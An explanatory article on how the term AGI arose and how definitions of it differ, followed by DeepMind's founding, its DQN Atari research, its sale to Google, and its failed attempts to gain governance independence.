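# DeepMind's founding mission and the organisations pursuing artificial general intelligence

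## What does "artificial general intelligence" mean, and where did the goal come from?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence (AI) with abilities about as broad as a person's. An AGI system could draft a contract, follow a physics lecture, plan a journey and work out why a colleague is upset, whereas most earlier AI systems could do only one kind of thing. The term dates from 1997 and spread through a small group of researchers in the 2000s. Shane Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. It was the first company to make AGI a business goal, according to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (Kahn, 2026). Few researchers openly pursued AGI at the time. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, parts of the largest technology companies and several Chinese labs now pursue it too, but they disagree on what would count as reaching it.

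### Why the goal fell out of favour

The goal of building machines with general intelligence dates from the beginning of AI research. John McCarthy coined the phrase "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 proposal for a workshop at Dartmouth College, according to Brooks's *The Origins of Artificial Intelligence*. Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence* reports that the first generation of AI researchers thought such machines were only a few decades away. In 1970 one of them, Marvin Minsky, predicted that machines would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke".

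Researchers did not build those machines, but they did succeed with narrow AI, meaning systems built for one kind of task. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could only play chess. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that some researchers saw such projects as a distraction from the field's original aim.

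It was risky to talk openly about building general AI in the 1990s, when the field was in an "AI winter", one of the slumps that have followed its booms. Ben Goertzel, a researcher who wanted to build general systems, recalls in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Musser) that people thought anyone who talked about building real thinking machines was "a nutcase". He took a doctorate in mathematics partly to avoid the narrow work then popular in computer science departments. At a workshop he helped organise in 2006, he found that many AI researchers had similar ambitions but kept quiet about them to protect their reputations. He told this story in an interview, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (Muehlhauser, 2013), where he also admitted that a main reason for promoting the subject was to attract money and collaborators for his own projects.

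Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time and is now a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Germany, told Scientific American that the new term "artificial general intelligence" worked as "a pejorative". In her view, it split researchers arbitrarily into those doing meaningful work and those wasting their time on limited problems, although some of those problems, such as teaching computers to play games, later helped the whole field forward.

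### Who named it

Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland, used the phrase in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 conference paper about arms races. Gubrud's worry was that weapons factories and armies able to run without people would let rival states rearm extremely fast and tempt each of them to strike first. By "advanced artificial general intelligence" he meant systems that match or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that can stand in for a human mind in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". They did not have to be conscious. They had to be able to run a mine, fly an aircraft or plan a battle. (Later accounts, including Kahn's, tend to quote the definition without the words "industrial or military", which makes it sound more abstract than it was.)

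Hardly anyone noticed Gubrud's paper. A few years later, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about ambitious AI projects under the working title "Real AI". In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel explains that he knew this title was too controversial and emailed friends for a better one. Legg, who had previously worked for him, suggested "artificial general intelligence" without knowing of Gubrud's paper. Goertzel dates the suggestion to "2002 or so", while *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote at Google DeepMind, dates it to 2001. The term "strong AI" already existed, but Goertzel disliked the implication that everyone else's systems were weak, and philosophers already used it for a claim about whether machines have minds.

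Goertzel and Pennachin wrote in the abstract of *Artificial general intelligence* (2007) that this kind of work had so far "kept a very low profile". Their definition required a system to have a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, to solve many kinds of hard problem in many different settings, and to be able to learn to handle problems it did not know about when it was built. Some later definitions leave out the requirement to learn. An annual conference series began in 2008, and the name remained in use.

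The word "general" is disputed. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural". Different problems need different abilities, and these can conflict. For example, young children learn fast and flexibly, but the same traits make them poor long-term planners. Goertzel concedes much of this. He writes that no real system will ever be totally general, but that some are more general than others. The goal of human-like breadth requires only this weaker claim.

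### Language models, agents and benchmarks

Large language models brought AGI into everyday conversation. These are programs that learn from an enormous quantity of text to predict which word comes next. Doing this well requires grammar and some knowledge of the subject, whether that is chemistry in a textbook or the behaviour of people with something to hide in a detective story. Developers then train the models further to follow instructions, and the resulting models can answer questions on almost any subject.

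An agent is a model that can take actions as well as answer questions. Software around the model lets it open web pages, edit files and run programs. The model then looks at the results and decides on the next step, without a person prompting it each time. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can fill in online forms, update customer records, organise calendars and build and test websites, according to *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Franzen, 2026).

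Researchers compare such systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule. In the original version of ARC-AGI, a well-known benchmark, each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured cells, each next to a transformed copy. The test-taker has to work out the rule for the transformation and apply it to a new grid.

Some older proposals defined AGI by a single test. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the research nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects several. Goertzel proposed recognising AGI when a robot could enrol at a university, take classes as people do and earn a degree. Nils Nilsson, one of the field's founders, suggested an "employment test", in which machines would have to do the jobs people are paid to do.

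### Breadth and level of performance

A system's breadth (how many kinds of task it can do) is separate from its performance (how well it does them). Musser contrasts a pocket calculator, which is far better than any human at arithmetic but can do almost nothing else, with the first large language models, which could barely put a paragraph together but could be asked about anything.

Many impressive AI systems are like the calculator in that they are good at only one task. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* lists Deep Blue alongside AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any scientist, and AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go. Making any of them better at its own task would not bring it closer to AGI in the sense Goertzel and Legg intended.

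Much of the disagreement about whether AGI already exists is about how much weight to give each dimension. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks "general" refers to breadth, and so concludes that AGI came with language models. He and the computer scientist Peter Norvig made that case in 2023. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects in Musser's article that a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the entire internet first, and that it would read far less than people do and learn better from it. His objection is about how a system acquires its abilities, which a definition based only on the number of tasks and the scores on them does not cover.

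### The definitions now in use

OpenAI's definition is the most quoted. Its Charter, a statement of principles from 2018, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is similar to Nilsson's employment test. It is unclear whether the definition includes manual work. Mitchell says that common definitions of AGI dropped physical tasks once it became obvious that machines would go on struggling to handle objects, and that the term came to cover what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. But nurses, cooks and builders also do economically valuable work, and if their work counts, software alone cannot meet the Charter's definition.

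Legg defines AGI by comparison with the human mind, without reference to the economy. His scale, summarised in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, begins with minimal AGI, an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people can typically do. The next level, full AGI, covers the whole range of human thought, including rare achievements such as a new scientific theory or a symphony. To test for minimal AGI, Legg would first give a system a broad set of typical human tasks. If it passed them all, teams of people with full access to its inner workings would spend months looking for weak points. He would call it AGI only if they found none.

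The psychologist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the industry's claims, thinks Legg has made the target easier. In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, he objects to a version of Legg's definition that requires "better than typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks". Marcus calls this a subtle redefinition that changes the standard the two had set in a public discussion the year before. Researchers also differ on whose performance counts as typical. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues use "a well-educated adult" in *A Definition of AGI*, while Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school.

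Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, sets the bar nearer to Legg's full AGI. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. His proposed "Einstein Test" is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity. Almost no human could pass this, which is the complaint in the online essay *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks*. People differ enormously, so "anything a human can do" is a far stricter standard than what a normal human can do. This is a fair objection to calling the standard "human-level", but a weaker one to using the test, since Hassabis expects AGI to transform science first, and an ordinary adult's abilities would not do that.

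Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, avoids the term AGI because it sounds too much like science fiction, according to *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu. He prefers "powerful AI", meaning AI that outperforms leading experts in most fields and works on its own, and describes it as "a country of geniuses" in a data centre.

Superintelligence, which goes beyond all of these, is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. The early AGI researchers expected it to follow AGI because they saw no reason why machines should stop at the human level, and Legg still expects AI to go far beyond human intelligence. People often conflate the two ideas in public discussion. Agüera y Arcas says many people who now say "AGI" mean what he would call superintelligence.

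Because AGI has so many meanings, a claim that it has arrived is hard to assess without a definition. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia made such claims in September 2026 without naming a definition, a test or a threshold.

### One system under five definitions

Suppose a company builds a system that does office work without supervision and better than experienced staff, including keeping accounts, drafting contracts, writing software and answering customers. But the system cannot learn from experience once its training ends, so if a manager corrects a mistake on Monday, it makes the same mistake on Tuesday.

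| Definition | Required breadth | Required level | Is the office system AGI (or the named equivalent)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | Most economically valuable work | Better than humans | Yes, if office work makes up most of that work |
| Legg's minimal AGI | Cognitive tasks that people typically do | A typical person | No |
| Hassabis's AGI | The full range of human cognitive abilities | Human, up to great scientific discoveries | No |
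| Amodei's powerful AI | Most fields | Better than leading experts | No, but a more expert version might be |
| Superintelligence | Nearly every kind of thinking | Far beyond the best humans | No |

The system is too narrow to meet Legg's definition. It can't learn from a correction, which nearly everyone can do, and a team looking for weak points would find this gap within a day or two. Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, count learning as one of ten faculties that general intelligence needs, and they expect a system with a serious weakness in any one of them to fail at some tasks that most people can manage. The system also falls short of Amodei's definition, because it outperforms experienced staff but not the leading experts in most fields. If its builders raised its skill far enough, it might count as powerful AI even though it still couldn't learn.

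Conversely, a system that learns as readily as a person and can do everything an ordinary adult can do mentally, but no better, would be minimal AGI. It would not meet the Charter's definition, because it would not outperform people.

The office system is plausible. Kahn wrote in March 2026 that language models could not learn from experience the way a person does. Huxiu describes a more recent case in which GPT-6 Astra invented a shorthand for tracking unfamiliar puzzle games but could not carry it from one task to the next. Whether this is a weakness may depend partly on what counts as part of the system. Developers can give an agent a place to save notes, and an agent that reads Monday's correction on Tuesday may avoid repeating the mistake. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and judge it by what it accomplishes, regardless of the mechanism.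 On that view, notes would count as learning if they did everything for the system that learning does for a person.

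## Why was DeepMind founded, and what did "solve intelligence" mean?

DeepMind's three founders wanted to build AGI and then use it on problems that people had failed to solve. They summed up their mission as "solve intelligence", then use it to solve everything else. As a research plan, the first step meant looking for a single learning algorithm that could master many different tasks. In December 2013, DeepMind's researchers described the first major test of this plan, a program that had learned to play seven Atari video games from the screen image.

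### The founders

Hassabis came to AI through games. At 13 he was the second-best chess player of his age in the world. According to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, watching his progress made him wonder whether a computer could learn from experience as he had. In 1998 he set up a games studio, Elixir, whose main project was an elaborate political simulation with hundreds of characters. The computers of the time could not run it as he had planned, so the studio released a cut-down version. It got lukewarm reviews, and Hassabis closed the studio in 2005. According to Millicosm's *Book Review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 history of DeepMind, programming game characters had convinced Hassabis that hand-written rules would never produce powerful AI.

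He then took a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London (UCL), where he studied memory and imagination. He said in The Kurzweil Library's *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* that it would be "crazy to ignore the brain as a blueprint".

While working as a software engineer, Legg read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and, as he later told TIME, concluded that there was an even chance of human-level AI by 2028. The forecast led him back to university in 2003, and he wrote a doctoral thesis in Switzerland called "Machine Super Intelligence". He then moved to UCL's Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit, which studies how brains process information. In 2009 he met Hassabis, who already thought along similar lines. In an Oxford Martin School seminar from his time at the unit, *What can the architecture of the brain teach us about artificial intelligence?*,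 Legg argued that the brain's overall design offered useful ideas for building AGI.

Suleyman was a progressive activist, not a scientist, and a childhood friend of Hassabis. While still at school, Hassabis had told him that the world needed huge simulations to help solve its worst social problems. Hassabis recruited him to DeepMind with a pitch at a poker game, according to TianPan.co's (2026) summary of Mallaby's book.

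The three men wanted different things from AGI. According to Millicosm, Legg talked about radically extending human life and Hassabis dreamed of working out how proteins fold, while Suleyman talked to nurses and found that they mostly needed better pagers. These differences mattered little at the start because life extension and protein folding both depended on building the general system first, though better pagers did not.

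### Peter Thiel and the other backers

The founders needed an investor who already took AGI seriously. Peter Thiel, an early investor in Facebook, funded the Singularity Summit, a conference for people who expected machines to become far more intelligent than humans. In a talk there in 2009, Thiel said his biggest fear was that such machines would take too long to arrive. Hassabis spent a year trying to get an invitation, according to Hodson, and when he spoke at the summit in August 2010, his main aim was to get a minute with Thiel.

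Legg also spoke at the summit and knew more people there. According to Millicosm's summary of Mallaby, Legg introduced Hassabis to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who introduced them both to Thiel. Hassabis then went to a party at Thiel's house and talked about chess, saying that the best players understood the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, which have the same nominal value. Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023) repeats the chess story from The New York Times.

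Thiel wanted the company to move to Silicon Valley. Hassabis recalled that Thiel had never invested outside the United States and thought nobody could build a big technology company anywhere else. But the founders persuaded him to let them stay in London. DeepMind raised £2 million, including £1.4 million from Thiel.

Other backers included Jaan Tallinn, a Skype developer who invested in later rounds, the venture capital firm Horizons Ventures, and Elon Musk, who later fell out with the company. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, held a few shares. According to Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders*, when Google bought the company in January 2014, Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, had about 27% of the shares, Hassabis 21%, Suleyman 5% and Legg 4%. The headline is true of each founder separately, but together the three held slightly more than the fund.

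By late 2012 Thiel had decided against investing more. *Book review*, another online discussion of Mallaby's history, attributes this to the price and to his view that AI had become too mainstream, which was an odd view for that year. According to Millicosm, Hassabis was by then spending half his time looking for money in California. Hodson, who relied largely on anonymous sources, writes that DeepMind still had plenty of cash when Google bought it. Both accounts could be right if Hassabis was worried about future costs, since salaries for AI researchers were rising fast.

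### 2010 or 2011?

Hassabis (2019) says in *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation* that DeepMind was founded in 2010, and Legg gives the same year. Some press reports from the time of its sale to Google give 2011, including Daily Research News' *Google Buys AI Start-Up DeepMind* (2014).

The British company register supports 2010 as the founding year. Companies House's *Filing history for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED* shows that the company was incorporated on 23 September 2010 as Friars 2022 Limited, with a solicitor as its only director. It took the name DeepMind on 15 November, the date Hodson gives for the official founding. Hassabis had already shown the DeepMind name and logo at the summit in August, before the company was incorporated.

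The founders took formal control on 7 December 2010, when Hassabis became a director and Suleyman became company secretary. Luke Nosek of Founders Fund joined the board in February 2011, according to Companies House's *People for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED*. Legg and Suleyman became directors in December 2011. The later date may therefore reflect when DeepMind gained an outside investor on its board and began to operate as a funded company.

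### What the founders expected and feared

In a 2011 interview, Legg put the chance of human-level AI at 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, assuming no war or other disaster intervened. At the end of that year he wrote that the most likely year was 2025. He also expected that within eight years there would be an impressive "proto-AGI", a system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language and could solve simple problems that were new to it.

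He called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered disease close behind. When the interviewer asked about human extinction, he said the chance of it within about a year of human-level AI was "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. He also worried that once other people shared his concern, large companies or governments might secretly panic, which could lead to an arms race.

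Legg explained why he helped to start a company to build AGI despite this belief by saying that safety research had "a bit of a chicken and egg issue". Nobody agreed on what intelligence was or how a human-level system would work, so nobody could say much about how to make one safe. In his view, researchers had to learn more about how to build AGI before they could control it. One can object that studying possible designs is different from building them, and that a company with investors will find it hard to stop at studying. Legg told TIME that he would talk to job applicants about how soon AGI might come and what it might do, partly to see how they reacted, because many people found such talk "completely bonkers".

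*Book review* quotes Mallaby's account of Hassabis's plan for reducing the danger. Hassabis hoped to gather the best AI scientists into a single team at a secluded research centre, where they could concentrate on making superintelligence safe. If everyone capable of building it worked together, they would have no rival to race against. The plan depended on other capable people joining, or at least not starting competing labs.

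### The mission as a research plan

Hassabis set out the scientific side of the plan in his 2010 talk. He said researchers had tried two routes to AGI. Some had written down rules for a machine to reason with, but he thought the mind was too subtle for that. Others were trying to copy the brain's physical wiring, which he compared to learning how Microsoft Excel works by watching a computer's transistors. He instead wanted to study the brain's algorithms, the general methods it uses to process information. For example, recent studies suggested that the brain replays experiences during sleep and draws general lessons from them, and he thought AI researchers should build systems that did something similar.

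DeepMind would combine these ideas with machine learning, in which a program improves with data or practice. *From academia to industry* (Legg, 2014) describes the aim as "artificial agents with general intelligence". "Solve intelligence" therefore meant understanding intelligence well enough to reproduce it in software. Hassabis compared the effort to NASA's Moon programme and said it would proceed through general-purpose learning machines, according to International Business Times (2015). The comparison is imperfect because everyone could tell when astronauts had reached the Moon, whereas the mission statement included no test for deciding when DeepMind had solved intelligence.

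The founders meant the second step, solving "everything else", literally. Hassabis gave a newspaper a list of fields he expected AGI to master, including cancer, climate change, energy, genomics and economics. The founders were betting that a general system would make all of them easier, so they worked on that first and put off the applications, whereas a conventional company would have built a system for one field. As a result, DeepMind had no obvious product. Hassabis had outlined a business in which it would design games to pay for its research, and Daily Research News described the company in 2014 as a maker of learning algorithms for online shopping and games.

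Neuroscience was a less certain guide than the plan implied. Hodson points out that scientists still know little for certain about how the brain works, and that in 2018 a team of Australian researchers questioned the findings of Hassabis's doctorate. But DeepMind did not need a complete theory of the brain, only a few ideas that worked in software and a way to find out which ones did.

DeepMind used games as its test. A game is self-contained, a program can play it thousands of times without doing damage, and the score shows whether the program is improving. A large collection of games also tests breadth, since a trick that works in one may be useless in another. In the 2011 interview, Legg said he would think AGI was close if a machine could learn to play "a really wide range of games" from what it perceived and transfer its understanding from one game to another.

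### How the Atari system learned

DeepMind chose games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s and 1980s. David Silver, who had studied with Hassabis at Cambridge and worked with him at Elixir, joined the effort as an expert in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) called their system a deep Q-network, or DQN, in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

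Reinforcement learning already had one famous success, TD-Gammon, a program that taught itself to play backgammon better than people. Researchers who tried the same method on chess and Go did less well, and many concluded that backgammon was a special case. Other work had shown that combining reinforcement learning with a neural network could make the network's estimates unstable. A neural network is a program made of layers of simple units, whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Because of these problems, most researchers had used simpler methods and told their programs what to look for on the screen.

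DQN had to find this out for itself. It worked as follows:

1. The software shrank each screen image to 84 by 84 grey pixels and stacked the last four images together. A single image of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving.
2. The network turned these pixels into one number for each action the player could take, such as moving left or firing. The number was an estimate of the total future reward from taking that action and playing as well as possible afterwards.
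3. The system usually took the action with the highest number. Sometimes it took a random action instead, so that it would come across moves it had undervalued. All its actions were random at first, and one in ten by the end of the first million frames.
4. It stored what happened: the images before the action, the action, the reward and the images after it.
5. It drew 32 stored experiences at random and adjusted the network's weights to make its estimates for them more accurate.

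The difficulty is in the last step, because the system has no list of correct answers. It makes do with its own later estimates. The value of an action should equal the reward it brings at once plus the value of the best action available next. If *s* is the current situation, *a* the action, *r* the reward, and *s′* and *a′* the next situation and a possible action in it, then the estimate Q(*s*, *a*) should move towards this target:

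target = *r* + γ × max Q(*s′*, *a′*)

Here "max" means the highest estimate among the possible next actions. The discount factor γ, 0.99 in the later version of DQN, makes a reward count slightly less for each step it is delayed. Training reduces the squared gap between the target and the current estimate.

Suppose the system is playing Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a bat to knock bricks out of a wall. It estimates that moving right is worth 2.0. It moves right and the ball breaks a brick, for a reward of 1. In the new situation, its estimates are 1.5 for moving left, 2.0 for staying still and 1.2 for moving right. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 2.0 = 2.98, so the original estimate was 0.98 too low. If the update closes a tenth of the gap, the estimate rises from 2.0 to about 2.10.

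Just before that, the bat was still getting into position and the system earned nothing. If moving right is the best action in the next situation, the target for the earlier move is now 0 + 0.99 × 2.10, or about 2.08, up from 1.98 before the update, so the earlier move gets some credit for the brick. Over millions of updates, credit spreads back from rewards to the actions that led to them. Each update also changes the estimates for similar screens that the system has never seen, because the network uses the same weights for every screen.

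In the submarine game Seaquest, Mnih and colleagues saw the predicted value jump when an enemy appeared, peak when a torpedo was about to hit the enemy, and fall back once the enemy was gone.

Learning from stored experiences in random order, known as experience replay, made the system more stable. Successive moments in a game are nearly identical, so a system that learned only from the latest ones might forget how to handle everything else. Performance became much worse when the team switched replay off, according to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*. The method resembles the replay during sleep that Hassabis had described in 2010, and the 2015 version of the work, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues' *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, calls it "biologically inspired". But the 2013 paper credits it to a 1993 report on robots and does not mention the brain. AI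 researchers had already invented replay, though neuroscience may have given DeepMind a reason to try it.

### The scores

In 2013 the team compared DQN with random play and with an expert human player who had spent about two hours on each game. The last column below uses a scale the team adopted in 2015, on which random play is 0% and the human's score is 100%.

| Game | Random play | DQN | Human expert | DQN on the human scale |
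|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 168 | 31 | 560% |
| Pong | −20.4 | 20 | −3 | 232% |
| Enduro | 0 | 470 | 368 | 128% |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 4,092 | 7,456 | 53% |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 581 | 3,690 | 11% |
| Q*bert | 157 | 1,952 | 18,900 | 10% |
| Seaquest | 110 | 1,705 | 28,010 | 6% |

DQN beat the human on three games and lost badly on three others. The researchers said it lost badly because those games require long-term strategy. They called its Beam Rider score "close to human performance", though it was only about half the human's score. DQN did much better against other learning programs, beating all earlier methods on six of the seven games.

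The 2015 version, published in *Nature*, covered 49 games. To make learning more stable, the team calculated the targets with an older copy of the network, which it updated only occasionally. DQN scored at least 75% as much as a professional games tester on 29 games, which the team counted as broadly human-level. In Breakout it discovered an excellent strategy, digging a tunnel through the side of the wall and sending the ball behind it. It did hardly better than random play in Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to get past several obstacles before scoring at all, so the agent had almost no rewards to learn from.

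The scores also measure only how well DQN and the human tester played after practising, and the tester learned far faster. DQN played each game for the equivalent of about 38 days, while the tester practised for about two hours. The tester could recognise a ladder or a key at once, whereas DQN began with no knowledge of objects.

### How general was it?

The learning method was impressively general. The team used the same network design and settings for all 49 games, which include boxing, car racing and shooting, and told the system only the score, the number of available actions and the number of lives left. They had chosen the settings by trying them on five of the games, so the other 44 were a fair test of whether the method worked on games it had not been adjusted for, and it worked on many of them.

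DQN was a general method, but it produced 49 narrow AI systems. Mnih and colleagues report that they trained a different network on each game. The network that played Breakout so well could not play Pong, although both games involve hitting a ball with a bat. A new network had to learn Pong from the beginning, without the head start a person would get from having learned Breakout.

By the standard of Legg's 2011 milestone, DeepMind had shown that one method could learn a wide range of games from the screen, but had not shown any transfer of understanding between them. The hardest games also took years longer to master. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning, dates success on a set of 57 Atari games to 2020, with a system that used an extra controller to manage its learning in the different games.

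## What happened to DeepMind's mission inside Google?

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 and has paid for its research ever since. The founders kept AGI as their goal but lost the argument over who would control it. They spent years negotiating for legal independence, but Google ended the talks in 2021. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab, and the combined group turned to Gemini, a family of language models that Google uses across its products. Hassabis handed over day-to-day control in August 2026.

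### The sale

Google would not say what it paid. Oreskovic and Roumeliotis (2014), in *Google to buy artificial intelligence company DeepMind*, repeated a figure of $400 million from the technology site Re/code. The news agency AFP reported $400 million to $500 million in *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014), and Efrati (2014), in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board*, put the price above $500 million. Later reports give higher figures. The Reuters story *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role* (ARY News, 2026) gives about $650 million, and The Times Magazine gives £400 million, which was worth roughly $660 million at the time. The early reports of $400 million may therefore have mistaken pounds for dollars.

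Re/code's sources said that Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, led the deal himself and that it was largely a way to acquire talent (Payne, 2014, *Google to buy artificial intelligence startup DeepMind*). That makes sense, since DeepMind had excellent researchers and almost nothing to sell.

DeepMind could have stayed independent, but Google offered computing power and a steady supply of money, according to 9to5Google's *DeepMind will control any artificial general intelligence it creates, not Alphabet/Google*, which summarises Hodson's 2019 article for The Economist's magazine 1843. In *The Infinity Machine*, Mallaby similarly writes that Hassabis was not keen to join Google but disliked spending his time on fundraising. Facebook offered more money, but Hassabis turned it down after talking to Mark Zuckerberg, who did not seem to see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or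 3D printing.

Musk also tried to buy DeepMind, supposedly to safeguard it for humanity. Thiel had stopped investing by then, and Musk seemed unlikely to raise enough money without him, whereas Google already had the computers. Accounts differ on whether Musk or Google offered the founders more autonomy.

### The ethics board

The founders attached conditions to the sale. Hassabis said in 2015 that Google had agreed not to use DeepMind's technology for military or intelligence purposes. Two people familiar with the deal told Efrati that Google had also agreed to set up an ethics board to prevent abuse of the technology.

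Hodson later reported that the board had a much stronger role than this suggested. In the year before the sale, according to a person familiar with it, the two companies signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. It prevented Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property, and gave the ethics board sole control of any AGI DeepMind built. The members' names were secret, though 9to5Google repeats a rumour that the board included all three founders. Hodson's source thought the agreement gave DeepMind solid legal backing.

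Even if that is right, the protection had gaps. It depended on somebody deciding that a system was AGI, and people in the field disagree about what the term means. A lab that improves its models a little every few months may never reach an obvious moment when control should pass to the board. The board would also have needed Google's data centres to run any AGI it controlled.

In 2015 the board met at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. The guests included Musk and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn. Inviting them fitted Hassabis's hope that everyone capable of building AGI would join a single effort, but by the end of the year both men were backing OpenAI, which Musk wanted as a rival to Google. Mallaby writes that Hassabis was angry because DeepMind had invited the two in good faith, and he felt they had used what they learned there against him.

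The board appears never to have met in that form again. This is hard to reconcile with Hodson's account that in 2019 an ethics board still had a legal claim over DeepMind's future AGI. Perhaps the contract survived and the founders remained on a smaller panel after the outsiders left. DeepMind would not say who the members were, so nobody outside could check whether the board was active.

The agreement's promise was about AGI, so it did not protect DeepMind's ordinary work. In 2016 the company set up a healthcare unit, DeepMind Health, to help hospitals run more smoothly and monitor patients, which was close to what Suleyman had wanted from the start. Two years later Google announced its own health division and absorbed the unit, months after DeepMind had closed contracts with its partner hospitals. Futurism, another outlet that summarised Hodson's article, says Google gave the hospitals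 and DeepMind little notice, and that people close to the matter described anger among the staff. Google then dissolved the outside panel that had reviewed the unit's work with Britain's National Health Service, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*.

### Project Mario

The founders evidently did not think the agreement was enough, because they went on to ask for DeepMind to become a more independent company within Alphabet, the holding company created in Google's 2015 reorganisation to own Google and several smaller businesses. Mallaby says the attempt was code-named Project Mario.

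The plan included a board of nine, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. Suppose the board decided by simple majority, and Alphabet wanted to put a powerful new system into its search engine but DeepMind's members thought it was unsafe. Each side would have three votes and would need two of the independents to reach a majority of five. Neither the founders nor Alphabet could therefore have controlled the company alone, whereas without such a board Alphabet, as the owner, could overrule the founders. A lot would have depended on who chose the independents.

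The Wall Street Journal revealed the negotiations in May 2021. According to extracts in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*, the founders had considered, among other ideas, a legal structure used by nonprofit groups, because they thought a single corporation should not control AI as powerful as the kind they were trying to build. According to Mallaby, Suleyman pressed hardest for formal oversight. Mallaby also describes considerable tension around 2017 between Hassabis and Sundar Pichai, who had succeeded Page as Google's chief executive and was more concerned with the near term.

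Google's interests conflicted with DeepMind's independence. It had bought DeepMind for its researchers and was spending heavily on their work. DeepMind reported a loss of £477 million for 2019, and that year its parent company wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. Under the nine-member board, Google might have kept funding a lab that could refuse to let it use the results. AI was also becoming more important to Google's business every year, which gave Google more to lose by making DeepMind independent.

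Google called off the talks, and Hassabis told staff on a video call in April 2021 that the effort was over. The founders were probably in too weak a position to win. They could threaten to resign, but they would have had to leave behind the computers they had sold the company to get. They also no longer all worked at DeepMind, since Suleyman had left for a policy job at Google at the end of 2019.

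Hassabis told staff on the same call that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. Hodson had reported two years earlier that the founders, not Google, controlled the ethics board. The two descriptions may refer to separate bodies, and the 2014 contract may have remained in force. But the founders had wanted people outside Google to have a real say over the technology, and they did not get that. Executives whose company stands to profit from a system may not be the right people to decide whether to hold it back.

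### AlphaGo and AlphaFold

While these talks went on, DeepMind built a system that could play Go, a board game with far more possible positions than there are atoms in the observable universe, too many for any computer to examine. AlphaGo used one neural network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate who was winning, so it only had to look ahead along lines of play that seemed worthwhile. It learned from records of human games and then by playing against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. Lee won the fourth game with a 78th move so unexpected that people called it the "Touch of God", according to the London Review of Books (2016). The match was an indirect test of the plan to "solve everything else", because nobody needed Go solved. Its value lay in the methods. Google DeepMind says that AlphaGo's successors have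 learned many different games, compressed YouTube videos and discovered more efficient algorithms. All of these tasks have a score that a computer can calculate quickly. Most of the problems on Hassabis's original list, such as cancer and climate change, have no such score, and a program cannot try a million treatments on a patient to learn which ones work.

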